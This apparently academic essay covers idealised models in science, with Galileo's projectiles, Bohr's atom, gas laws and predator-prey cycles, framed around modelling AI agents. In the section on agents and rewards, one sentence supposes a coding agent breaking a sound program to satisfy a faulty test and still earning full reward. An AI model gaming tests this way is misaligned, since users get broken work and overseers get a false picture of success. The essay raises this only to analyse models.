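# Simplified models of AI agents and when the factors they leave out matter

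## What an idealised model is

An idealised model is a simplified description of some part of the world that contains at least one statement its maker knows to be false. Physicists describe surfaces without friction, biologists treat every fox in a population as identical, and economists write about buyers who know everything and never choose badly. Researchers also use idealised models to predict what AI agents will do. AI agents are programs, today usually built around a language model, that choose and carry out actions over many steps. The models describe agents that do not exist, such as ones that never make reasoning errors or that pursue one fixed goal whatever happens. How much one can learn about real agents from these models depends on what the false statements leave out and on what one wants to predict.

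### Galileo's frictionless plane

The standard early example comes from Galileo's *Two New Sciences* of 1638. Galileo asks the reader to imagine a particle moving along a frictionless horizontal plane. If the plane has no end, the particle keeps the same speed for ever. When the plane does end, the particle keeps its horizontal motion past the edge but also begins to fall. The horizontal distance grows in proportion to time and the distance fallen grows with the square of time, so the path is half a parabola.

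Galileo wrote the book as a dialogue, and the other speakers object at once. In the translation on the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Projectiles*, Simplicio points out that a flat plane touches the round Earth at only one point, so a ball rolling away from that point is going uphill and must slow down. Air also resists everything that moves through it. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, concedes all of this, including that the real path is not a parabola. He then considers how large the errors are. The longest artillery shot of the day covered four miles, and the centre of the Earth is about four thousand miles down. With those figures, at the end of the shot the gap between the flat plane and the curved ground is about 0.002 miles, or one two-thousandth of the distance covered.

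Air is harder to account for because its effect depends on the body's weight, speed and shape, and Salviati doubts that anyone could describe it exactly. He advises proving the theorem without air and then applying it within the limits that experience teaches. He reports that when a lead ball and an oak ball of the same size fall 150 or 200 cubits, the gap between them at the end is less than a hundredth of that distance, although the lead weighs ten or twelve times as much. He makes an exception for firearms, whose shot travels much faster than an arrow from a bow.

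The third speaker, Sagredo, states another premise of the argument, that the sideways and downward motions combine without disturbing each other. The philosopher Ernan McMullin thought Galileo's great insight was to understand a complex situation by "first taking the causal lines separately and then combining them" (quoted in Bakshi 2022, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*). This works only if no cause changes the effect of another. Otherwise, even a perfect understanding of each cause by itself gives the wrong total.

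### Falsehood, silence and inexactness

A model's target system is the real thing we use the model to learn about. Galileo's target was a flying cannonball or arrow, and his model was a particle moving through empty space above a flat Earth. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in the model, such as zero friction. An abstraction leaves out a feature of the target without misdescribing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates both with the textbook model of the planets, which gives each planet's position over time. The model omits what the planets are made of and what colour they are, which is an abstraction. It also treats the planets as perfect spheres, which is an idealisation.

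Some philosophers use "abstraction" more loosely, to include neglecting a factor that has an effect. It is simpler to use a separate term, "omitted factor", for anything that affects the target system and that the modeller leaves out or sets to a convenient value. Air is an omitted factor in Galileo's model, and would be one even if he had never mentioned it. The philosopher of economics Mäki observes in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* that declared omissions are easier to criticise than silent ones. Economists usually state that a model economy has no foreign trade, but they tend to leave out people's concern for fairness without saying so.

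An approximation is something else again. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains the difference with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction, the speed v at time t obeys

dv/dt = g − kv,

and the solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small, the first term, gt, is nearly right early in the fall. A physicist who uses v = gt to describe the body in the medium has made an approximation, an inexact description of the target. If she uses it to describe a different body, one that falls in a vacuum, the equation is exactly true of that body, and she has an idealisation that stands in for the target. Both omit the friction k.

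The distinction matters when the stand-in is a limiting case. Norton stretches a ball of radius 1 in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. Its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the limiting shape is an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give the wrong number, however far the ellipsoid was stretched. A reasoner with unlimited computing power is also a limiting case, so we can't assume that very capable finite reasoners behave almost as it does.

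De-idealisation means putting an omitted factor back into a model to check whether the result survives. It need not be complete. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have idealised the procedure, and that physicists justify models with checks that fall well short of correcting every false assumption.

### Weisberg's three kinds of idealisation

Scientists put falsehoods into models for different reasons. The philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted this practice into three kinds in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). Elliott-Graves and Weisberg add in *Idealization* (2014) that each kind has its own justification.

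In Galilean idealisation, people simplify a problem so that they can solve it now, and expect to add the detail later. For example, Galileo's parabola describes a projectile's path without air resistance, which people can add once they have the mathematics or computing power to handle it.

Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference to what is being explained and permanently leaves out the rest. The economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market explains the price gap between new and used cars solely by unequal information, since the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not. Adding mileage and paintwork would make the model more realistic but obscure the explanation.

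Multiple-models idealisation uses several models with conflicting assumptions, because no single model serves every purpose. Physicists treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid when they estimate its binding energy, and as particles in separate shells when they explain why certain nuclei are unusually stable.

Mäki thinks that Weisberg's Galilean kind of idealisation conflates convenience with temporariness. A modeller may drop a factor because it makes the equations hard and later discover that it hardly matters, so there is no reason to put it back. Mäki also denies that the "core" causes of the minimalist kind are fixed in advance, since which causes count as core depends on the question. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, argues that the multiple-models kind misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important way in which scientists use many models together.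 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice on distortions that modellers cannot remove without dismantling the whole model.

A critic of a simplified model of an AI agent can use the scheme to decide what to ask for. If the modeller promised to add detail later, the critic can ask where it is. If the modeller claims to have isolated the decisive cause, missing detail is not an objection by itself, and the critic has to show that something left out is also decisive.

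### Musgrave's three readings of one assumption

Weisberg's kinds of idealisation describe whole modelling strategies. A finer distinction, from a debate in economics, applies to single assumptions. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended false assumptions with the dictum "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had not separated three things an economist may mean by an unrealistic assumption. For example, "the agent makes no mistakes" is a different claim depending on which of the three is meant.

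A modeller who leaves out mistakes may mean that they have a negligible effect on what the model predicts. To test this claim, the modeller can measure how often the agent errs, add errors to the model at that rate, and check whether the prediction changes by more than they can tolerate. Observing an error is not enough to refute the claim. The result also depends on what is being predicted. An agent that errs once in a hundred steps may well choose the same tool as one that never errs, and still fail to finish a job of several hundred steps. Mäki makes the same point about trade. The claim that foreign trade has a negligible effect on inflation is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, and more likely to be true if the central bank will accept a rough forecast.

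On another reading, the sentence limits the theory to agents that make no mistakes. Finding out whether the theory applies to a particular agent then requires checking whether that agent makes mistakes on the tasks in question, and adding errors to the model would not help with that. An agent that does make mistakes falls outside the theory, so it does not refute it. But if every agent makes mistakes, the theory predicts nothing.

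Or the modeller may be ignoring the agent's mistakes temporarily, to keep the first version simple. Musgrave calls this a heuristic assumption. It can be tested by building the later version, in which the agent does make mistakes, and checking whether the result still holds. Until then, the assumption lends the result little support. As Mäki notes, saying that an assumption will be dropped later is a claim about what modellers do, whereas claims that a factor has negligible effects, or about the domain where a model applies, are partly about the target system.

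Galileo can be read as using all of these within a few pages. On this reading, he treats the Earth's curvature as too slight to matter, limits the theorem to dense round shot and excludes guns, and leaves corrections for air until later. He was fairly open about which was which, but Musgrave worried about people who are not. He conjectured that an assumption often begins as a claim of negligible effect, becomes a restriction of domain under criticism, and ends as a mere first step, without anyone noticing the change. It is easy to imagine this happening with AI. A researcher assumes that errors hardly matter. When critics produce errors that do, the researcher answers that the theory concerns more capable agents than today's. When the critics doubt that any agent will be so capable, the researcher calls the theory a starting point for further work. The assumption now supports much less, even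 though its wording in the paper has not changed.

### Agents, rewards and utilities

Models of AI agents share a small vocabulary, most of it from economics and statistics. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. Suppose a company gives a language-model agent a program that fails one of its tests. The fault may be in the program or in the test, and the agent can edit the program or stop and ask the user.

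The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, here 0.8 that the program is at fault and 0.2 that the test is. Its utility function gives each outcome a number: 10 for a correct repair, −20 for damaging a sound program, and 6 for asking, whichever is at fault. Editing straight away is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 on average, which is less than 6, so an agent that maximises average utility asks. If it reads the files first and this raises its probability that the program is at fault to 0.95, editing is worth 8.5, so it edits. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The best policy in this example is to edit when the probability that the program is at fault exceeds about 0.87 and to ask otherwise.

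Reward is the numerical score that developers use to train the agent, or that theorists use to define the best policy in a formal model. The company might give a reward of 1 if every test passes at the end and 0 if not. This reward does not match the utilities above, because an agent that damages a sound program to satisfy a faulty test still earns the full score. A modeller who assumes that the trained agent "wants" reward, or that it wants what the company meant the reward to measure, adds an idealisation and should be ready to state which of Musgrave's readings applies to it.

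The utilities and probabilities are idealisations as well. A language model need not contain anything that corresponds to the numbers 0.8 or −20. Economists have long idealised people in the same way. LSE's *Idealisation*, a lecture on the philosophy of science, gives the example of assuming that human preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are consistency conditions (for example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water), and anyone who meets them all chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. People often violate the conditions, but economists use the model anyway because they believe it still captures something about how groups behave.

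### Why researchers model AI agents this way

Idealised models are needed for present AI agents because the agents are too complex to predict by studying them directly. A large language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Its developers can read every number but generally cannot work out from them what the agent will do in a new situation. They can run the agent and watch it, but that only shows what it does in the situations they try. To say anything about other situations, they need an account of which features of the agent and its surroundings matter, and any account short enough to reason with will leave out most of the system.

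People want to know how more capable AI agents would behave before anyone builds them, since some mistakes would do more harm if they were discovered afterwards. These agents can't be run yet, so researchers study models of them, much as biologists study fruit flies and mice to learn about human beings. But a biologist can eventually compare the mouse with a human patient, while a model of an unbuilt agent can't yet be checked against the real thing. Mäki argues that a model may represent a target that is merely possible, which makes a model of an unbuilt agent legitimate. He also warns that some modellers stop asking whether their model resembles anything and study it for its own sake, and this is easier to do when the target doesn't exist.

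It also makes Musgrave's tests harder to carry out. Galileo could check whether air resistance was negligible by dropping two balls. Nobody can measure the error rate of an agent that does not exist, so a claim that its errors will be negligible needs other support, such as a more detailed model that includes errors, or measurements on present agents and a reason to think they apply to the agent in question.

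## Why a false model can be justified: the case of Bohr's atom

Philosophers of science disagree about how much support a false model needs before anyone should rely on it. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom is a good case for comparing their answers. Physicists accepted, corrected and abandoned it within about fifteen years, and they can now say which of its assumptions were false and how much most of those false assumptions mattered.

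### Bohr's assumptions and his prediction

Hydrogen gas gives off light when an electric current passes through it, but only at certain sharp frequencies. By 1913 physicists knew a simple rule for these frequencies:

ν = R(1/n₂² − 1/n₁²)

Here ν is the frequency, n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, and R is the Rydberg constant, 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. With n₂ = 2 and n₁ = 3, for example, the rule gives hydrogen's red line. Physicists lacked a theory of the atom from which the rule followed.

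Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, pictured a single electron circling a positively charged nucleus. "For simplicity" he treated the electron's mass as negligible beside that of the nucleus, so that the nucleus stays still, and the electron's speed as small beside that of light. He made the orbit circular, which he said did not affect the calculation for a single electron. He gave the electron a definite path, like a planet's. He also assumed that it could stay in certain orbits without giving off light, though he knew that under the accepted theory of electricity a circling charge would lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. He pointed out that real atoms do not collapse.

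The prediction takes only a few lines. Let W be the energy needed to pull the electron away from the nucleus, and let m and e be its mass and charge. Ordinary mechanics then fixes how many times per second it goes round:

ω = √2 W^(3/2) / (π e² √m)

Mechanics alone permits any value of W. To pick out particular values, Bohr supposed that a nucleus capturing an electron sends out n quanta of light, each with half the frequency of the final orbit. Since a quantum of frequency ν carries energy hν, where h is Planck's constant, this means W = nhω/2. Eliminating ω gives

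W = 2π²me⁴ / (n²h²)

An electron that drops from orbit n₁ to orbit n₂ gives up the difference between two such energies. If it does so as a single quantum, the light has the frequency

ν = (2π²me⁴/h³)(1/n₂² − 1/n₁²)

This is the observed rule, and the expression in front should equal the Rydberg constant. Other people had measured m, e and h in unrelated experiments, so Bohr had nothing to adjust. He got 3.1 × 10¹⁵, about 6% below the observed value, and said the gap was within the experimental uncertainty of the constants. That was reasonable, because physicists at the time measured the ratio e/m rather than m itself. The charge therefore in effect enters the formula to the fifth power, and a 1% error in e shifts the answer by 5%. Luo and Chua quote McMullin's later statement that the fit "was good to three figures". This is true with modern values of the constants, which give 3.290 × 10¹⁵,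 but not of Bohr's own calculation.

### What happened when physicists put things back

Some of the model's false assumptions are easy to correct, such as the assumption that the nucleus stays still. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and letting both move lowers the predicted Rydberg constant by about 0.05%.

Relativity was more interesting. In the lowest orbit, Bohr's formulas put the electron's speed at about 1/137 of the speed of light, a ratio that physicists write as α. Relativistic corrections depend on the square of this ratio, so they amount to a few parts in 100,000. The German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld worked them out in 1916. Vickers, a philosopher of science, describes how Sommerfeld built on Bohr's model to derive a formula for the allowed energies of an undisturbed hydrogen atom. To first order in α² it can be written as

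W = (2π²me⁴/n²h²)[1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

where k is a whole number from 1 to n that describes how elongated the orbit is. For n = 2 the formula gives two energies in place of Bohr's one, and they differ by about one part in 75,000. Spectroscopists had already seen lines split in this way, which they called fine structure. If the electron moves very slowly compared with light, α² is close to zero, the bracket becomes 1, and Bohr's result returns whatever the value of k. So neither the circle nor the neglect of relativity was responsible for his success.

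By contrast, adding a small term cannot make Bohr's definite orbit more accurate, because in modern quantum mechanics the electron in a hydrogen atom does not follow a path. In its lowest state it has no orbital angular momentum, while an electron moving in a circle must have some.

This makes Sommerfeld's success rather puzzling. Physicists still use his formula for the fine structure, but they now derive it from a theory that includes electron spin, which nobody knew about in 1916. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". Sommerfeld had made the model more realistic in one respect, and its predictions improved as they should have, but the model was still wrong about what an electron in an atom does.

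### Friedman and Cartwright: how much truth a model needs

Friedman, whose 1953 essay Musgrave criticized, would answer that no theory has completely realistic assumptions, so realism can't separate good theories from bad ones. A good theory is one that predicts accurately enough for the purpose at hand. On this view, the unrealistic orbit doesn't count against Bohr's atom, which should be judged only by how well it predicted.

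Bohr's contemporaries mostly behaved as Friedman would have advised. Luo and Chua cite the historian Helge Kragh, who found that the model won over sceptical physicists mainly by explaining phenomena that other theories could not. Kragh also found that, before Schrödinger offered a replacement, physicists turned against the Bohr–Sommerfeld theory, largely because its predictions kept disagreeing with experiment.

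But a model's past successes don't show where else it will work, so someone who wants to use it in an untested case needs to look at more than those successes. Bohr's model worked for hydrogen and for helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons, but it failed for ordinary helium, which has both. Its earlier successes would not have revealed that one more electron would make such a difference. The model's assumptions gave at least a hint, since Bohr had said that the assumed shape of the orbit was harmless only for systems with a single electron.

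Nancy Cartwright's *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) is about explanation rather than prediction. Cartwright argues that the fundamental laws of physics are not literally true of real things. The law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but if the masses also carry electric charge, the total force on them is different. The law is strictly true only of objects in a model where no other forces act. On Cartwright's account, explaining a phenomenon means building a model that fits it into a theory, and the model may need properties that the real thing lacks. Bohr's electron fits this description well. It obeys the law of electric attraction but is exempt from the law that circling charges radiate, and this combination of rules made the spectrum calculable.

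If Cartwright is right, a model's ability to explain something is poor evidence that the model is true. Some philosophers think she concedes too much in the case of Bohr. Ghins (2012) argues in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom* that the model is consistent, contrary to what many people believe, and that it supports a moderate and selective realism, the view that a successful theory can justify belief in some of its parts. This view is attractive because physicists still hold that atoms have definite energy levels and that the frequency of the light matches the difference between two of them, although they have abandoned the orbits. But it was much easier to sort the parts this way after 1926 than before.

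### McMullin and Strevens: falsehoods that can be removed or ignored

McMullin wrote his 1985 paper on Galilean idealisation partly in reply to Cartwright, and Bohr's atom was one of his main examples. He thought that a false model can teach us about the world if scientists can correct its falsehoods one at a time. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, sets out two conditions: the model must approximate the target system, and theory must supply ways to restore the missing details without tuning the corrections to the data. McMullin's best argument is that such corrections usually fail for a model that is simply wrong. If adding relativity to Bohr's atom produces a splitting of spectral lines that spectroscopists observe, the original model probably got something right.

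The history of the fine-structure formula weakens this argument, since a model that described the electron wrongly had the same success. But it doesn't refute the argument, because Kronig was surely right that such agreement is unusual. Wayne objects instead that even Galileo's pendulum fails McMullin's test. Air resistance on a pendulum bob depends partly on the square of its speed. With any such resistance, however small, the swings eventually shrink, whereas the ideal pendulum swings for ever. Physicists can calculate the real motion, but they first assume that it is an oscillation whose size and timing change slowly. Wayne thinks this assumption comes from watching pendulums and is not a correction that the theory supplies.

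Wayne's example shows that whether an idealisation can be corrected, as McMullin requires, depends on how long the prediction has to hold. The ideal formula can be as accurate as we like over any fixed number of swings if the resistance is small enough, but over an unlimited time it is wrong however small the resistance is.

Michael Strevens, in his 2008 book *Depth*, makes a stricter demand but allows the falsehoods to stay. *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth* (Bokulich 2016) quotes the central passage. An idealised model has two parts, one containing the factors that make a difference to what we want to explain, and the other containing the idealisations. The claims in the second part are false, but readers can learn from them which features of the real thing don't affect the outcome. For example, readers of Bohr's paper learn from his motionless nucleus that the nucleus's motion has nothing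 to do with why the lines follow the rule they do, without concluding that the nucleus is infinitely heavy. An idealisation of this sort is informative, and needs no apology or later replacement.

As with Mäki's point about core causes, whether Bohr's model can leave out relativity depends on what it is used to explain. Without relativity, it can still explain why the frequencies follow the simple rule, but not why each line is split.

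The orbit is a problem for Strevens whichever question we choose. Bohr's derivation of the energies requires the mechanics of the orbit, so it depends on the false part of the model when, on Strevens's account, it should depend on the true part. Bokulich doubts that models in general can be divided into these parts as cleanly as Strevens proposes, and says we have to look at scientific practice to find out. Strevens can consistently reply that Bohr's atom predicted the spectrum without explaining it, because he holds that no causal account of explanation lets a false model explain. This reply is less convincing the surer we are that Bohr explained something.

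### Bokulich, Batterman and Rice, and Potochnik: falsehoods that stay

In a 2011 paper, Alisa Bokulich used Bohr's atom to argue that a model can explain even if nobody can de-idealise it. Her main condition, according to Lawler and Sullivan's *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, is that the model and the phenomenon must have the same counterfactual structure in the relevant respects. This means the model must correctly predict what would happen if things were different.

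Bohr's paper contains a test of this. According to his formula, doubling the charge of the nucleus makes every frequency for a given pair of orbits four times as high. Helium's nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, and helium that has lost one electron has one left, like hydrogen. For this helium, the formula gives a series of lines that the astronomer Edward Pickering had found in the light of a star, and others that Alfred Fowler had produced in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. People generally attributed these lines to hydrogen, but Bohr correctly assigned them to helium. The orbits are fictional, but someone who reasons with them gets the right answer about how the spectrum depends on the charge of the nucleus.

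Bokulich also requires that scientists be justified in using the model for the phenomenon in question. Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, sees a tension in this, because it is unclear how a fiction can explain by itself if it needs a justification from elsewhere. Lawler and Sullivan suggest a way out, although not one that Bokulich would like. They argue that in many supposed cases the explanation is not the model but something true that scientists learned by working with it. In Bohr's case, one could say that definite energy levels explain the lines, and that the orbits were how Bohr found the levels. This seems plausible to someone who has quantum mechanics to draw on, but in 1913 there was no other way to find them.

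Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's 2014 paper *Minimal Model Explanations* offers another reason for keeping falsehoods in a model. Systems that differ greatly in their small-scale details sometimes behave alike on a large scale. Physicists say these systems belong to the same universality class. For example, imaginary particles that hop between points on a grid can reproduce the flow of a real fluid, though a real fluid has no grid. Batterman and Rice hold that such a model explains its target because both are in the same class, not because their parts are alike. Scientists still need to show that the details don't matter, but a single argument can do this for all the false details at once.

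Physicists have such arguments for the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. With suitable relabelling, it also describes a gas close to the critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. Older theories give a value of 3 for δ, a number that describes a fluid near that point. Luo and Chua report that Gaunt and colleagues calculated about 5.2 from the Ising model in 1964, when experiments suggested about 4.2. This was only slightly closer than the older value, but agreement improved as both the calculations and the experiments got better. Bohr's atom doesn't fit this pattern, because the Rydberg constant depends on the exact mass and charge of the electron, while universal behaviour stays the same when such details change. If only membership of a universality class could justify keeping a false assumption, Bohr's orbit would have no justification.

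Angela Potochnik questions whether scientists should have to justify their idealisations in this way. In a 2017 book she describes idealisations as "rampant and unchecked", and thinks they should be. Scientists with limited time and limited minds are trying to understand particular causal patterns, and a false assumption can help them even when what it misdescribes has a large effect. As Luo and Chua present her view, some idealisations are permanent because nobody is trying to remove them, and scientists put little effort into showing that everything they ignore is unimportant.

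This clearly has some merit, since chemists still use models like Bohr's. Physics Today's *Bohr's molecular model a century later* describes simple extensions of his treatment of the hydrogen molecule that need only elementary algebra, and their results agree well with quantum-mechanical calculations done on supercomputers. But the reason to trust the algebra is that someone checked its results against those calculations.

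### Luo and Chua: checking against a less idealised model

Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argued in 2019 that removing every falsehood from a model would require a complete and accurate description of its target, which nobody has. Luo and Chua take this argument against de-idealisation seriously, and several of these philosophers would accept it. Knuuttila and Morgan add that scientists more often start with something simple and build on it than start with the real world and simplify it, though philosophers tend to imagine the second. When a model is built up from something simple, there are no simplifying steps to retrace. The interlocking distortions that Rice describes are a further obstacle to de-idealisation. If de-idealisation requires a complete description, Bohr's model had no justification in the 1920s, since nobody then knew what was inside a proton.

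Luo and Chua agree that complete de-idealisation is out of reach, but deny that it is necessary. A model has some justification when scientists show that it is close to something they have reason to think is more realistic, even if that is another idealised model. Sommerfeld's atom still had a structureless nucleus and definite orbits, but it allowed for relativity, so physicists could use it to find out whether ignoring relativity had mattered in Bohr's model. How close the two models must be depends on what the simpler one is for. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions. The justification covers only the conditions in which the comparison holds, so scientists must also find the limits of those conditions.

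They describe three main ways to make the comparison. One stays within a single family of models and varies a number. The ideal gas law, PV = RT for one mole, treats molecules as if they had no size and did not attract each other. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals put both back:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here P is pressure, V volume, T temperature and R the gas constant (not the Rydberg constant), while a measures the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up. When a and b are zero, this is the ideal gas law. We can also use the equation to work out when their effects are small enough to ignore. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the two equations give pressures that differ by about 0.4%. In a quarter of a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62. The van der Waals equation is also an idealisation, but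 it is good enough to show where the ideal gas law stops working.

Sometimes no such number is available, and scientists compare models built in different ways. The first exact descriptions of black holes assumed a perfectly symmetrical object. They contained a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite, and for a long time physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced it. The equations for a slightly lopsided object were too hard to solve, so they could not settle the question that way. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead proved that singularities arise without any symmetry, given certain general conditions. One condition was a trapped surface, a region from which even outgoing light is bent inwards. Later work showed that these surfaces can form from a wide range of starting conditions.

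This is a form of robustness analysis, but it is weaker than varying a number because the theorems define a singularity differently, as a place where the path of a particle or light ray ends. Such a place need not have infinite curvature. Luo and Chua admit that a singularity can meet one definition without meeting the other, and say that the comparison works where both apply. They also allow comparisons between different fields, such as gravitational and electromagnetic waves, if the similarity is physical and not just in the equations.

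The remaining method is to compare a model with measurements repeatedly as scientists refine it. The Moon's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and Newton's first calculation gave only about half the observed rate of turning. The gap was large enough to make people doubt the law of gravitation. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one stage further, and the extra terms accounted for the missing half. Luo and Chua would consider a single success weak evidence. They look for a pattern in which refinements shrink the error across many kinds of measurement, and the leftover error indicates how far to trust the model at each stage. The lunar example only partly fits their method, because the error came from an unfinished calculation, which is an approximation in Norton's sense, and not from a false assumption about the Moon.

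Bohr's atom fits better. Its predictions improved as physicists refined it, then stopped improving as they applied it to new measurements, so the method would have supported the model at first and counted against it later. But the method would not have shown in 1916 that the orbits were false. By then Bohr's result had passed a comparison with a more realistic model, and Sommerfeld's formula had matched measurements well. Luo and Chua can accept this, because the checks supported only the use of the model for hydrogen's energy levels, not the conclusion that electrons really follow ellipses.

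### Whether a modeller owes a check

A physicist in 1914 who wanted to apply Bohr's formula to an unmeasured spectrum would have had neither Sommerfeld's correction, which was two years away, nor quantum mechanics, which was more than ten. Friedman would tell her to check how well the formula had predicted spectra so far. Potochnik would ask what she wanted to understand, and would not expect her to show first that everything Bohr left out was unimportant. The others would all expect her to account for the false assumptions, but in different ways. Strevens would ask whether each one makes a difference to the spectrum, and Batterman and Rice would want a general argument that such details can't matter. Bokulich would want a reason to think that the model is right about what would change under different conditions, and the helium lines had begun to provide one.

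McMullin's view is close to Luo and Chua's, but they disagree about how far accurate predictions can justify a model. McMullin distrusted corrections that scientists adopt because they work. His example was the early quantum theory of electrons and light, in which physicists removed infinite quantities from their calculations by a procedure they could not justify theoretically. He called such a model suspect "no matter how good the predictive results". Luo and Chua reply that a model is very unlikely to keep agreeing with increasingly varied and precise measurements by luck. Freeman Dyson defended the procedure by its results in 1949, and physicists found a theoretical justification in the 1970s. It would be odd to say that nobody had good reason to trust the theory until then.

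If nobody has built the target yet, researchers cannot measure it repeatedly. They can only compare the model with a more realistic one in the same family, or with one built on different assumptions.

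## When a small omission changes the outcome: falling balls and predator-prey cycles

Sometimes a more realistic model is simple enough to solve, so we can calculate the effect of leaving a factor out. Two examples are a model of a falling ball that omits air resistance and a model of predator and prey populations that omits crowding. Air resistance changes the ball's fall by an amount that may or may not matter. Even slight crowding changes what the populations eventually do.

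### A steel ball and a table-tennis ball

Suppose someone drops a ball from a height h of 20 metres. Without air, it lands after a time of √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second per second. This gives 2.02 seconds for every ball.

For balls of ordinary size, air resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed. A falling ball therefore speeds up until the resistance equals its weight, and from then on it falls at a constant terminal speed, v. If u is its speed at a given moment, then

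du/dt = g(1 − u²/v²),

and the time it takes to fall a distance h is

t = (v/g) arcosh(e^(gh/v²)),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. When gh/v² is small, this is close to √(2h/g) × (1 + gh/(6v²)). Leaving out the air then makes the predicted time too short by a fraction of about gh/(6v²).

The quantity gh/v² is half the ratio of air resistance to weight at the speed the ball would reach in a vacuum. A steel ball 5 cm across has a mass of about half a kilogram. With standard values for the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre) and the drag coefficient of a sphere (0.47), its terminal speed is about 95 metres per second. So gh/v² is about 0.022 and the error is about 0.4%, or seven thousandths of a second, which is too small to notice with a hand-held stopwatch.

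A table-tennis ball is 4 cm across and has a mass of 2.7 grams. Its terminal speed is only about 8.6 metres per second, which makes gh/v² about 2.6. The exact formula gives a fall time of 2.92 seconds, about 45% longer than in a vacuum. The short formula gives 44%, which is closer than one could expect with a ratio this large. The exact formula also leaves out factors such as buoyancy, which offsets about 1.5% of the ball's weight and adds roughly 1% to its fall time.

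As in Mäki's example of foreign trade, whether a model can leave out the air depends on what is being modelled and what is being predicted. For the steel ball, leaving out the air makes the predicted fall time wrong by 1% for a drop of about 56 metres and by 19% for a drop of a kilometre.

The error in the landing speed is about gh/(2v²), three times the error in the time. A student who timed the steel ball to measure g and ignored the air would get 9.74 m/s² instead of 9.81. That is accurate enough for a school laboratory, but not for a surveyor mapping small differences in gravity from place to place.

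### Volterra's endless cycles

During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and fishery statistics showed that predators had become a larger share of the fish. When fishing recovered after the war, their share fell again. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to explain this. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, describes the model he used, which Alfred Lotka also proposed. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators,

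dx/dt = rx − axy
dy/dt = bxy − my

Without predators, the prey (x) multiply at rate r. The predators (y) eat them at a rate proportional to both populations, with a as the constant of proportionality. Predators die at rate m, and b sets how quickly they multiply by eating prey. Neither population changes when x = m/b and y = r/a.

From any other starting point with both species present, the populations go round in cycles for ever. To see why, consider the quantity

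V = bx − m ln x + ay − r ln y

The rate of change of V along any solution is (bx − m)(r − ay) + (ay − r)(bx − m), which is zero, so V stays constant. On a graph of predators against prey, the points with a given value of V form a closed loop around the equilibrium, so the populations return to their starting values and repeat the same cycle. With r = 1 and m = 0.5 per year, a = 0.02 and b = 0.005, the equilibrium is 100 prey and 50 predators, and a small cycle takes about nine years.

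Volterra left out crowding. Without predators, his prey would multiply without limit. The simplest correction subtracts a term that grows with the square of the prey population:

dx/dt = rx − axy − εx²

Without predators, the prey now level off at r/ε. Unless crowding is so severe that the predators starve, the two species still have an equilibrium at x* = m/b and y* = (r − εx*)/a.

Let u and w be the distances of the two populations from this equilibrium. If they are small enough for us to ignore their products, the equations become

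du/dt = −εx*u − ax*w
dw/dt = by*u

The trace of this linearised system is the coefficient of u in the equation for u plus the coefficient of w in the equation for w, which equals −εx*. For equations of this form, disturbances die out if the trace is negative and grow if it is positive. When the populations oscillate, the oscillations shrink in proportion to e^(−εx*t/2).

In Volterra's original equations ε is zero, so the trace is zero and the cycles neither shrink nor grow. Any positive ε makes them die out. Large cycles shrink too, because a version of V centred on the new equilibrium falls at the rate εb(x − x*)².

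In the numerical example, suppose the prey would level off at 10,000 without predators. Then ε is 0.0001, and at equilibrium crowding reduces the prey's growth rate by only 1%. Each cycle is about 4% smaller than the one before. A biologist who counted the animals for ten years would be unlikely to notice, and Volterra's equations would be accurate enough for her purposes. After 500 years, though, a small cycle would have shrunk to about 8% of its original size. If crowding were ten times weaker, this would take 5,000 years. Any crowding makes the cycles shrink, so the prediction of endless cycles is wrong however small ε is.

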